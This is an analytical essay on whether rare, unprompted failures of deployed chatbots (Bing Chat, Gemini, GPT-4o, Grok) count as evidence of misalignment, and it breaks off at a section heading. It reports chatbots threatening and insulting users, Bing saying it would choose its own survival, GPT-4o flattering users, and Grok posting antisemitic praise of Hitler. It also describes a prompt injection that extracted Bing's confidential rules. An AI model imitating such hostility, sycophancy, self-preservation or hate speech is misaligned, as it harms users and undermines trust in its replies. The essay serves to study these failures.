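# Unprompted rare failures of deployed chatbots as evidence about their alignment

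## The argument from rare failures, and what is needed to follow it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Nearly everything they write is harmless. But a few times since 2023, a widely used chatbot has turned hostile, bigoted or absurdly flattering towards people who were apparently not trying to make it misbehave. It is not obvious what these episodes show about the systems.

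Four cases are the best known. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing Chat insulted some of its users, threatened their reputations and compared them to Adolf Hitler (O'Brien, *Is Bing too belligerent?*). In 2024, Google's Gemini asked a Michigan student to die in the middle of a homework session on the problems of ageing adults, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X (Burke, 2025, *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*).

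Yet the same products answer nearly all requests without trouble. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about Bing Chat's first week, reported that 71% of users gave its answers a thumbs-up and said most users would not run into the bad behaviour. Better figures exist for a later model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from two weeks of March 2026 and had another model grade the replies. Per 100,000 replies, the grader found 63.4 with harassment, 39.0 with hate and 3.7 with unsafe help towards self-harm. These numbers probably overstate how often the model attacks someone unprompted, because the harassment category does not separate insults the user asked for from those the user did not.

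How much should the rare reply weigh against all the ordinary ones? Answering that takes some knowledge of how a reply comes about.

### From text prediction to a reply

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the strengths of a neural network's internal connections, called weights, until it predicts the next word of a text well. This takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which Anthropic's *How AI gets its character* calls a "document completer". It has no particular tendency to be useful. If it is given the opening of a recipe or a threatening letter, it continues the text, because its training text contained plenty of both.

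Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective body of material. OpenAI says that when it updates GPT-4o, the model first learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with reward signals and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the process Anthropic's *Glossary* describes, people rank two or more texts, and training steers the model towards outputs like the ones they ranked higher. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their weighting shapes the finished model.

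This fine-tuning shifts probabilities without deleting anything, so the model may still have a very low probability of writing a kind of text that the base model could write. It also scores only the replies that come up during training, and nobody can tell in advance how its effects will carry over to an unusual conversation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. The system also includes a system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Over the July 4 weekend of 2025, for instance, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). The model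 receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and any web pages or posts that the product has fetched as one stretch of text, and continues it. Operators can change a system prompt quickly. To curb GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI edited the prompt late on a Sunday night, whereas restoring the older model took around 24 hours.

Then there is chance. A model writes in tokens, fragments of about 3.5 English characters each in the case of Anthropic's Claude, and at each step it assigns a score z to every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

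pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes lower-scoring tokens more likely as it rises. Suppose only two tokens compete, one with a score of 8 and the other with a score of 3. At a temperature of 1, the lower-scoring token comes up about once in 150 draws. At 2 it comes up about once in 13, and at 0.5 about once in 22,000. Operators cannot always eliminate this randomness. The programming site Real Python notes that even a temperature of zero does not make results fully deterministic, and that Anthropic's API rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

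Sending the same message twice can therefore produce a kind reply and a cruel one. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled reply to a given input shows a given behaviour. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a tester who sends the input a hundred times has a 99% chance of never seeing the behaviour, but if a million people each send it once, about a hundred of them will see it.

### What "aligned" means

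The French AI safety centre CeSIA uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment as the problem of building machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". A single system is aligned to the degree that it reliably tries to do what its developers and users legitimately want, within ethical limits. The key word is "try", which need not involve feelings or a conscious plan. A chatbot tries to help in the sense that its replies consistently serve that goal.

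Trying is different from succeeding. A coding assistant that works on the user's task and produces a program that crashes is unreliable, and it may be perfectly well aligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts flawed code, fabricated information and misleading advice under "reliability challenges", apart from loss of control and from malicious use. (The word "reliably" in the definition of alignment applies to the trying.)

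Factual errors are mostly failures of reliability, but the same false statement can also be a failure of alignment, depending on the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues' category for fabricated facts covers only replies that present something as true when the model's own written reasoning indicates that it is not. A wrong date is a failure of alignment if it follows reasoning that contains the right one, but only an error if the model shows no sign of having the right date.

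Resistance to deliberate misuse is another separate property. It concerns how a system responds when someone tries to get harmful help from it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Developers have tested for this heavily. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that the safety evaluations that could block a launch had focused mostly on "direct harms performed by a malicious user". The four episodes are interesting because they involve no obvious malicious user. An abusive message to a student also doesn't look like a slightly flawed attempt at homework help.

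### Two standards for judging a system

Let D(x) be the share of normal use that a given input x makes up, where an input is everything in front of the model when it replies, and let q(x) be the elicitation probability of some harmful behaviour on that input. The average-case standard judges a system by its harm rate:

harm rate = Σₓ D(x) · q(x)

If some harms are worse than others, one multiplies each by its severity before adding up, and the sum becomes an expected harm. The worst-case standard ignores how common an input is. It looks at the maximum of q(x) over a stated set S of inputs. (Taking the maximum over possible replies as well would make the standard useless, because random sampling leaves almost every string of words some tiny probability.)

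Suppose a regulator's average-case standard allows a harm rate of at most 10 in a million, and its worst-case standard requires that no ordinary input have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting harm. Two hypothetical systems receive the same traffic, in which one conversation in a million is of an unusual kind, such as a very long homework session.

| | Abusive replies in usual conversations | Abusive replies in the unusual kind | Harm rate | Worst elicitation probability |
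|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 in a million | 20 in a million | 20 in a million | 20 in a million |
| System B | none | 1 in 2 | 0.5 in a million | 1 in 2 |

System B easily passes the average-case standard but badly fails the worst-case standard, while System A does the reverse. With 100 million conversations a day, A produces about 2,000 abusive replies and B about 50, so most people would be better off with B unless they have the unusual kind of conversation.

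The worst-case standard depends heavily on the choice of S. If S contains every possible text, including the cleverest attacks, the standard mainly tests resistance to misuse, and a system could fail it without ever having harmed an ordinary user. The standard is much milder if S contains only what people say when they are not trying to cause trouble, and the four episodes bear on this milder version.

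RLHF raises a model's average score over the training prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that training for average-case performance can fail to control the probability of rare events that do serious harm. Searching for the inputs that cause such events is only a partial remedy, because there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

Still, engineers often accept good average performance. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives the example of Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that programmers use because it performs so well on average, even though its worst-case running time grows with the square of the list's length. The paper rejects the comparison for advanced AI, arguing that a capable system with bad objectives would seek out the edge cases, that a single failure could be catastrophic, and that good behaviour in tests might conceal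 objectives that surface only in deployment. Applying this reasoning to present chatbots would take further argument, because an insult from a search assistant is not a catastrophe and does not show that the assistant was seeking out edge cases. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* cautions that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst.

A more ordinary reason for concern already applies to chatbots. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures when people use a system millions of times. This is still average-case reasoning, since the expected number of failures is the harm rate times the number of conversations. This concern counts against System A more than against System B.

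### The argument in four premises

The argument from rare failures runs as follows.

1. The failures were unprompted: they were seriously bad behaviour in ordinary use, and the user was not trying to produce them.
2. They belong to the model, and not only to its surroundings, such as the system prompt or the text that the product fetched.
3. They reveal tendencies that average harm rates hide.
4. Such tendencies count against calling the system aligned.

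If all four premises hold for an episode, the episode is evidence that the system was less well aligned than its low harm rate suggests. The argument has to be made separately for each episode, because an episode that easily satisfies one premise may not clearly satisfy another.

Bing Chat is the hard case for premise 1. Microsoft wrote that the chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions and that the unintended style took "a lot of prompting" to bring out. Whether these failures count as unprompted depends on how far a user can push before a failure should be called prompted.

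Grok's antisemitic posts test premise 2. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the posts came after the change to Grok's system prompt, and that the xAI team blamed "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. If the instructions and the code fully explain the posts, the same model would not have written them under different instructions and code.

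Premise 3 depends on telling a tendency from an accident. System B has a tendency to turn abusive, which it does half the time on one recognisable kind of input, while System A's failures are accidents, unlucky draws that could come up anywhere. It is unclear whether a single draw, such as Gemini's message to the student, can show which sort of system produced it. Google called the message "non-sensical", which is close to calling it an accident. Rate measurements may not help much with something so unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the company's method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

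An average can hide a tendency because the tendency is rare or because nobody measures it. GPT-4o tests premise 3 with a case of the second kind. Its flattery was not rare, but OpenAI's pre-release evaluations still looked good, in part because none of the evaluations that decided the launch tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests.

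Whether to accept premise 4 depends on which of the two standards a reader applies, and no episode can settle it by itself. A reader who judges by the average can grant the first three premises and still hold that System B is the better aligned of the two, while one who judges by the worst ordinary input will think one message to one student is enough, provided it came from a tendency. This disagreement matters less in the GPT-4o case, because a behaviour that common would also have worsened the average, had anyone measured it.

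## What makes a failure unprompted: Bing Chat in 2023

The argument's first premise is that the user was not trying to produce the bad behaviour. This is often a matter of degree, because people can contribute to a hostile reply in many ways short of asking for one. A rough scale of user involvement has four levels:

1. An ordinary request. The user wants information or help with a task, and corrects the chatbot when it gets something wrong.
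2. An emotional or probing conversation. The user talks about feelings, or asks out of curiosity about the chatbot's rules, opinions or nature.
3. Deliberate provocation. The user insults, deceives or baits the chatbot to see what it will do, or asks it to imagine a nasty character.
4. An engineered attack. The user writes text designed to make the system break its instructions, for example by posing as one of its developers.

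A failure is better evidence about normal use when the prompt that caused it is closer to an ordinary request. Ordinary requests make up most of the traffic, so even a small chance of failure on them affects many people, whereas a failure that needs an elaborate attack may affect only the attacker. Attackers also try many wordings and keep the one that works. If each of 2,000 wordings has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing out a threat, the attacker has about an 86% chance of getting at least one, and a screenshot of it will look the same as if it had come on the first try. A reply is also weaker evidence about the model when the user has done more to shape it. A chatbot that writes menacing lines when asked to play a menacing character is doing roughly what the user wanted.

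Emotional and probing conversations are the level that is hard to classify, because they are neither routine searches nor attempts to break the chatbot. In its post on Bing Chat's first week, Microsoft wrote that testers were using the chat for "social entertainment" and welcomed this as a use it had not fully foreseen. Microsoft therefore could not easily dismiss such conversations as abuse of the product.

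### The first ten days

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and gradually let in testers from a waiting list. The chatbot could search the web and hold long conversations. Users soon discovered its internal codename, Sydney, and began using that name for its stranger behavior.

One of the discoverers was Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany. He told the chatbot that he was an OpenAI developer working on its alignment and asked it to print "the full Sydney document". It produced what appeared to be its confidential rules, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in full in *Bing* (2023). This was an engineered attack, known as prompt injection. Von Hagen posted the result on Twitter. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that five days later, after joking with friends about what AIs thought of them, he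 asked Bing what it knew about him. The chatbot correctly listed public details about him and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

Looking up one's own name is an ordinary use of a search engine. In the version of the exchange that Willison quotes, von Hagen also asked the chatbot which was more important, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. It replied that its rules were more important, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. This probing question introduced the idea of a conflict, as did a later one about whose survival mattered more. Tangermann reported in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* that Bing answered the later question by saying it would probably choose its own survival. The chatbot's first description of him as a threat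 is harder to attribute to his questions, since his attack had taken place days earlier in a different conversation.

In the clearest case of a failure after an ordinary request, a Reddit user asked Bing on February 12 where the new *Avatar* was showing. Bing replied that the film was not showing yet because it would come out in December 2022, although it also correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that his phone might have a virus. The user remained mild, giving reasons and saying that he had meant well throughout. Bing called him "unreasonable and stubborn", told him he had not been a good user, and offered a button for admitting that he was wrong. Willison thought the screenshots were real, though he was not certain, because they resembled other reports and the poster's comment history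 looked genuine.

Another user asked Bing to translate a text that contained some odd words, after removing a mention of its source. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #1*, Bing found the source online, refused to translate, and protested that it was not sick, violent or psychotic and that the user was hurting its feelings. The text was peculiar, but asking for a translation is a very ordinary request.

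The most famous conversation is much harder to classify as prompted or unprompted. On the evening of February 14, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to the chatbot for about two hours. He told The Ringer (2023) that he had begun after seeing screenshots of people testing its limits. According to Mowshowitz's step-by-step account of the transcript, Roose asked about the codename, the rules and how the chatbot felt about them, and then asked it to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. He asked which destructive acts would satisfy this shadow self. Bing wrote a list, which the system deleted, so he asked again in hypothetical terms and got another list. He kept pushing until the chatbot called him manipulative and asked him to stop. He then rebuilt its trust with easier questions, assured it that he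 was its friend, and asked for a secret it had never told anyone, and it replied that it was in love with him.

Much of this lies between probing and deliberate provocation. In his column, carried by The Irish Times as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), Roose describes the declaration of love as coming "out of nowhere", which is hard to reconcile with a request for a secret between friends. Sean McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares this sort of exchange to improvised theatre. For much of the hour after the declaration, Roose tried to change the subject and said that he was happily married, but the chatbot kept telling him that he did not love his spouse, according to a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023). Roose had clearly done a lot to produce the confession,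 but he was trying to end what followed, and most users in his place would have expected a search assistant to drop the subject.

An Associated Press reporter's long quarrel with Bing also began with the reporter probing the chatbot. It complained about news coverage of its mistakes and became more hostile as the reporter asked it to explain itself. By the end it had compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

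In other cases, the user plainly provoked Bing. Mowshowitz notes that one user whom Bing called a rude liar apparently was lying when he claimed to be a particular person with superpowers. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter *Stratechery*, asked the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite, and it produced a vindictive alter ego named Venom. Bing made one of its worst threats to the philosopher Seth Lazar, telling him that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him before deleting the messages. It is unclear whether he provoked it, because neither TIME nor Mowshowitz describes what he had typed beforehand.

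Microsoft's claim that the unintended style took a lot of prompting is therefore true of only some of the best-known exchanges. The *Avatar* quarrel and the translation are enough to satisfy the first premise, if the screenshots are genuine.

### What Microsoft did

On February 15 Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could go wrong. By February 18 it had capped the chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. Microsoft's update on the change justified the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

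Even if Microsoft was counting messages from both sides, a conversation of 50 messages had 25 questions, well past the point at which the company said trouble could start. So at least that 1% of conversations were in the range it considered risky, which is a lot for a popular product. The cap removed long conversations from normal use, but it did not make the model any less likely to misbehave in one.

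Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a setting that let users choose a more precise or more creative tone.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Fortune (2023) reported that months before the launch, an earlier version of Sydney had told a user in India, named Gupta, that nobody would believe or care about a complaint. A tester in India had also described such misbehaviour in a forum post on November 23, 2022, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024). Yet Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote on Twitter in February that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year without any complaints of this type.

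Microsoft had tested Bing Chat a good deal. *The new Bing*, an April 2023 document on Microsoft's approach to responsible AI, describes testing by red teams, groups of experts who try to make a system misbehave, and by non-adversarial testers. Microsoft also ran simulated conversations in which another program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the harmful ones. Experts wrote the templates for these conversations around harms they already had in mind. Parakhin said that the team had concentrated on accuracy, responsible AI and security, and that the simulated user was less creative than real people and very nice by default. Such a user would probably not have insisted for a dozen messages that the year was 2023.

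### What caused the hostility

Observers proposed three main causes, and each fits some of the exchanges better than others.

The first is hurried fine-tuning. Willison remarked that ChatGPT, public since the end of November 2022, had produced nothing like Bing's range of bizarre screenshots. He suspected that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on written rules, including one that Sydney should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Mowshowitz, developed this idea further, proposing that Sydney was a version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues without RLHF.

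The difference matters because a model trained to imitate sample dialogues gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. If it writes one petulant reply, that reply becomes part of the text it has to continue, and the most likely continuation is more petulance. RLHF trains the model on replies it wrote itself, so it has some chance to learn to return to normal. Gwern saw two signs that Sydney had only been trained to imitate. Its sentences were repetitive, which is typical of base models, and Microsoft's launch presentation described fine-tuning, simulated conversations and filters but didn't mention reinforcement learning.

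Part of the hypothesis turned out to be right. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks (Fortune, 2023). The *Wall Street Journal* later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to release GPT-4 without more training. The absence of RLHF is less certain. The *New Yorker* later reported that Microsoft did use RLHF, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers, but did not make clear how much of this happened before the launch. Parakhin mentioned models trained with RLHF when he described the new tone settings around the beginning of March, which could mean either that the method was new to Bing or that Bing had used it all along. The evidence supports insufficient fine-tuning fairly well, but does not establish that there was no RLHF at all.

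The second cause is the length of the conversations. Microsoft said long sessions went wrong because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and because it tended to reflect the user's tone. In its April document, Microsoft called the result "conversational drift". Parakhin added that in a long exchange the model became confused about who had said what, so it sometimes predicted the user's next line instead of answering the user. If someone in the conversation was arguing, the model would most likely continue the argument.

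This explanation fits the Associated Press quarrel and Roose's second hour, but it fits von Hagen's case poorly. Under the leaked rules, the chatbot was supposed to introduce itself with "This is Bing" only at the start of a conversation. The reply in which it ranked its rules above his safety opens with those words, which suggests it was the first reply of a new session. The *Avatar* user's tone cannot explain the chatbot's hostility either, because that tone was not hostile.

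The third cause is web search. According to Microsoft's April document, the model's input included the top search results. When a user asked about Bing or its critics, those results could include reports of Bing's earlier misbehaviour. The chatbot had evidently found von Hagen's tweets about the rules, since it mentioned them in its reply to him.

News coverage of the chatbot could provoke an angry reply, which then became a news story that could provoke another. Ars Technica reported on the prompt injections on February 10. By February 13, according to beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, a Reddit user was showing that article to the chatbot, which rejected it angrily. When a reporter for Tom's Hardware asked about the article, Bing called it a hoax by someone who wanted to harm the chatbot. Ars Technica then covered the angry reaction, and according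 to Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, the chatbot called the journalist who had written that story "the culprit and the enemy".

Search explains why people who had written about Bing got such a hostile reception, and it makes their place on the scale less clear. Someone could type a perfectly ordinary question and have the search tool add a provocation to it. It does not explain why the model took news coverage as a personal attack, when it could simply have summarised the article. Nor does it explain an argument about what year it was. The three causes are compatible, and the likeliest account is that weak fine-tuning left a model that long arguments and unflattering search results could easily upset. (The choice of a wounded, resentful character in particular is a matter for research on personas.)

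### Hubinger's worry about larger models

In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) collected eleven of the exchanges. He was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed, and thought the failures were worse than the ones people had provoked in ChatGPT. His "scary hypothesis" was that Bing Chat was built on a larger pretrained model, and that such failures are harder to remove from larger or more capable models. He cited earlier research in which larger models, when they played an AI assistant, more often expressed a desire for things like power or self-preservation.

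Hubinger was right that the underlying model was new and more powerful than ChatGPT's. The rest of the hypothesis was tested early, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of fine-tuning it with human feedback. If the size of the model had been the main obstacle, the finished GPT-4 should also have threatened people, but it did not become known for that. Models have since become far more capable, and open hostility towards users has remained rare. The low harassment rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater capability makes hostility harder to remove, although nobody published a comparable rate for Bing in 2023.

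In 2024, however, Gwern wrote that people were still reporting Sydney-like characters in newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's own Copilot, perhaps because those models had learned from text about Sydney. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that reinforcement learning puts a smiling mask on a system, and that the mask stays on only if nobody pushes too far. Bing's improvement also does not refute the broader claim in Dung (2023), *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, that more capable systems should be expected to be harder to align in general. A system could stop insulting people and still have worse, less visible faults. Hubinger's narrower worry, about removing the kind of behaviour seen in Bing, has so far held up poorly.

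### Whether the examples were fairly chosen

A critic replying under the post also disputed Hubinger's choice of examples. The critic argued that if Hubinger had wanted to show Bing doing things Microsoft did not want, most of his examples should have been invented sources, which were probably far more common than threats. The critic concluded that Hubinger had chosen the examples on some other basis and that the list was easy to misread. For instance, a model that writes about wanting to kill someone is not necessarily planning anything.

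The critic was probably right about the frequencies. The writer Dmitri Brereton checked Bing's launch demonstration and found errors in it. In a comparison of two clothing companies, the chatbot made up many of the figures for Gap and gave Lululemon's earnings per share as $1.65 when they were $2.00. Microsoft conceded in its April document that the chatbot could produce statements with no basis in its search results, and that early tests found this more often with calculations, financial data, dates and prices. There is no public count of threats or mistakes for February 2023, but it is very unlikely that threats were more common.

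The screenshots cannot be used to estimate how often Bing gave harmful replies, because people posted the replies that shocked them, Hubinger picked from those posts, and commentators relied on the same small collection. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky mentions that he had no access to the chatbot and was going by tweets and articles.

The collection still allows a comparison with ChatGPT, whose users had also been posting its most alarming replies for more than two months. If selection alone had made Bing look hostile, it should have made ChatGPT look hostile too. The comparison is imperfect, because the first Bing screenshots drew in people like Roose who wanted to see the behaviour for themselves, and because only Bing was reading about itself on the web. But these differences do little to explain why Bing quarrelled with a user over cinema times.

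Hubinger himself replied that he had chosen the examples because they were misaligned with what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted, and that hostility towards customers was surely among the things they wanted least. He added that the hostility was new, whereas ChatGPT already invented sources. The critic answered that an invented fact could be worse for Microsoft, because someone might act on it, lose money and sue.

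The critic's answer is somewhat persuasive as a point about total harm. If one answer in 20 contained an invented fact and one in 10,000 contained a threat, the threats would have to be 500 times as bad, on average, to do as much harm. Many people would rather be insulted by a search engine than make a bad decision based on a false figure.

Severity matters more when the question is alignment. An invented earnings figure is usually a failed attempt to answer the user's question, so it counts mainly against the system's reliability, whereas telling someone he has been a bad user doesn't attempt to answer anything. The *Avatar* conversation contains both faults. Bing's first reply was merely wrong about the film, and a correction should have ended the matter, but Bing then defended its mistake against the person it was supposed to help.

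## Whether a failure belongs to the model or to its instructions: Grok in 2025

Weak fine-tuning, long conversations and search results probably all contributed to Bing's hostility, but only the fine-tuning is a fact about the model itself. The second premise is that the bad behaviour belongs at least partly to the model. Grok is the hard case for this premise because xAI blamed a few lines of instructions and said the model was not the cause.

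People who call a chatbot misaligned may mean the trained model, the product built around it (including its system prompt, the posts it fetches and its filters), or the company. The company's intentions are a separate question, because a company could want something bad and build a product that does exactly that.

The source of a failure affects how far it spreads and how to fix it. A fault in the model also appears in the software of other businesses that pay to use the model, and removing it usually takes more training. The company can fix a fault in the system prompt by deleting the line that causes it. If the company wants the bad behaviour, it won't apply either fix.

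### The "white genocide" replies of May

In mid-May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball, animals or taxes. When one user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok's answer did not mention baseball. Czopek points out that there is no evidence that the South African state has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

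xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. The explanation is plausible. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media for *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* that it is hard to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, but that changing the system prompt could force it. Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025), in *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized*, report that independent researchers got similar replies by putting a short text before each question. The text told the chatbot always to treat the "white genocide" claims as true and to cite the chant "Kill the Boer".

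The topic came from the instruction, but the model had some part in how it carried the instruction out. A press officer given the same order would wait until somebody asked about South Africa, whereas Grok raised it in unrelated conversations. The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks an xAI employee probably added the line without realising that Grok would do this. The baseball reply also mentioned that South African courts had called the narrative "imagined", so the instruction seems to have controlled what Grok talked about more than what it presented as fact.

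### From "improved" to "MechaHitler"

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it wrote that political violence from the American right had been more frequent and deadly than violence from the left. He promised an overhaul and asked X users to post "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for use in training. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

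The line about politically incorrect claims that xAI added to the system prompt that weekend applied only to claims that were "well substantiated". xAI also added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Grok's replies became more partisan. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes in *No, Grok, No*, someone posted that films are almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and a user asked Grok what there was to know. Grok's answer included "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". When another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, Grok named Jewish executives.

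At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code that prepares Grok's input. The company later said that the update brought back old instructions about how to interpret X posts and was live for 16 hours.

The worst posts came on July 8. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". According to Maginative (2025), a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, and Grok named the Steinberg account and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", an antisemitic catchphrase. When users asked what it meant, Grok said that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". One then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler, and when someone asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called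 itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, members of the US Congress complain that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, 2025).

xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that day and stopped Grok's text replies, so that for a while it could answer only with images. The company also said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posted it. A new model, Grok 4, came out on July 9 as planned, and the apology followed late on July 11.

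### How far users baited it

Users call on Grok by tagging it, so nearly all its posts are replies. The July posts count as unprompted only if the users were not trying to make it say bigoted things. Musk suggested that they were, writing on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

Many of Grok's offensive posts were responses to provocation from users. The question about a historical figure appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of a social network popular with extremists, who was celebrating what Grok had already written. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users prompted it to write violent rape narratives. The name MechaHitler seems to have come from a question that offered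 Grok a choice of two offensive labels, though Mowshowitz remarks that Grok could have picked the other one.

But Grok added the remark about the surname on its own. Asking who is in a picture or what a strange comment means is an ordinary request. The Steinberg account was certainly bait, but it was aimed at anyone on X who might get angry. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that Musk's point had some validity but did not fully explain the pro-Nazi posts.

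Mowshowitz cautions that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so the reply in any one screenshot may look spontaneous when it was prompted. Hidden instructions are less likely to explain the surname remarks as a whole, since Grok kept defending them to several different users.

In a larger sample of Grok's behaviour, its rudeness usually followed the user's lead. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected over a million tweets from conversations that Grok took part in between March and early October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, and three annotators read them all. Few were unprompted; usually the user had asked Grok to play a character, or had sworn at it and got swearing back. One user wanted a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal translated in the style of Snoop Dogg, with curse words.

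The sample provides little information about July 8 itself. The classifier detected no identity attacks in a period that includes the Hitler posts, so either the collection must have missed most of them or the classifier failed to detect them. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers could collect them.

### What xAI's tests can show

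To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. In the statement that Willison reproduces, the company blamed three lines in the old instructions:

- one telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend politically correct people;
- one telling it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response;
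- one telling it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already contained.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging, and led it to reinforce any leanings that users had already brought out, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. One hostile reply could then make the next more likely to be hostile, as in Bing's quarrels.

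xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted in NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The ablations cannot support this claim. If the bad replies stop when a line is gone, the line was part of the cause given the model that xAI was testing. The model was presumably the same in every run, so the tests could not reveal what it contributed. Someone who finds that a room stops burning when nobody strikes a match has learned nothing about whether the furniture was unusually flammable.

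The statement also omitted how many replies xAI compared and how often each version went wrong. Outsiders therefore know which lines the company blames, but not how strong an effect those lines had.

Musk's explanations varied. He blamed users and, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, "a system prompt regression". On July 12, just after the apology, he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This is hard to reconcile with a cause independent of the model. The two accounts are partly compatible if training left Grok able to write fluent neo-Nazi posts and the old instructions led it to do so, but then the model was still part of the cause.

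### Giving the same lines to another model

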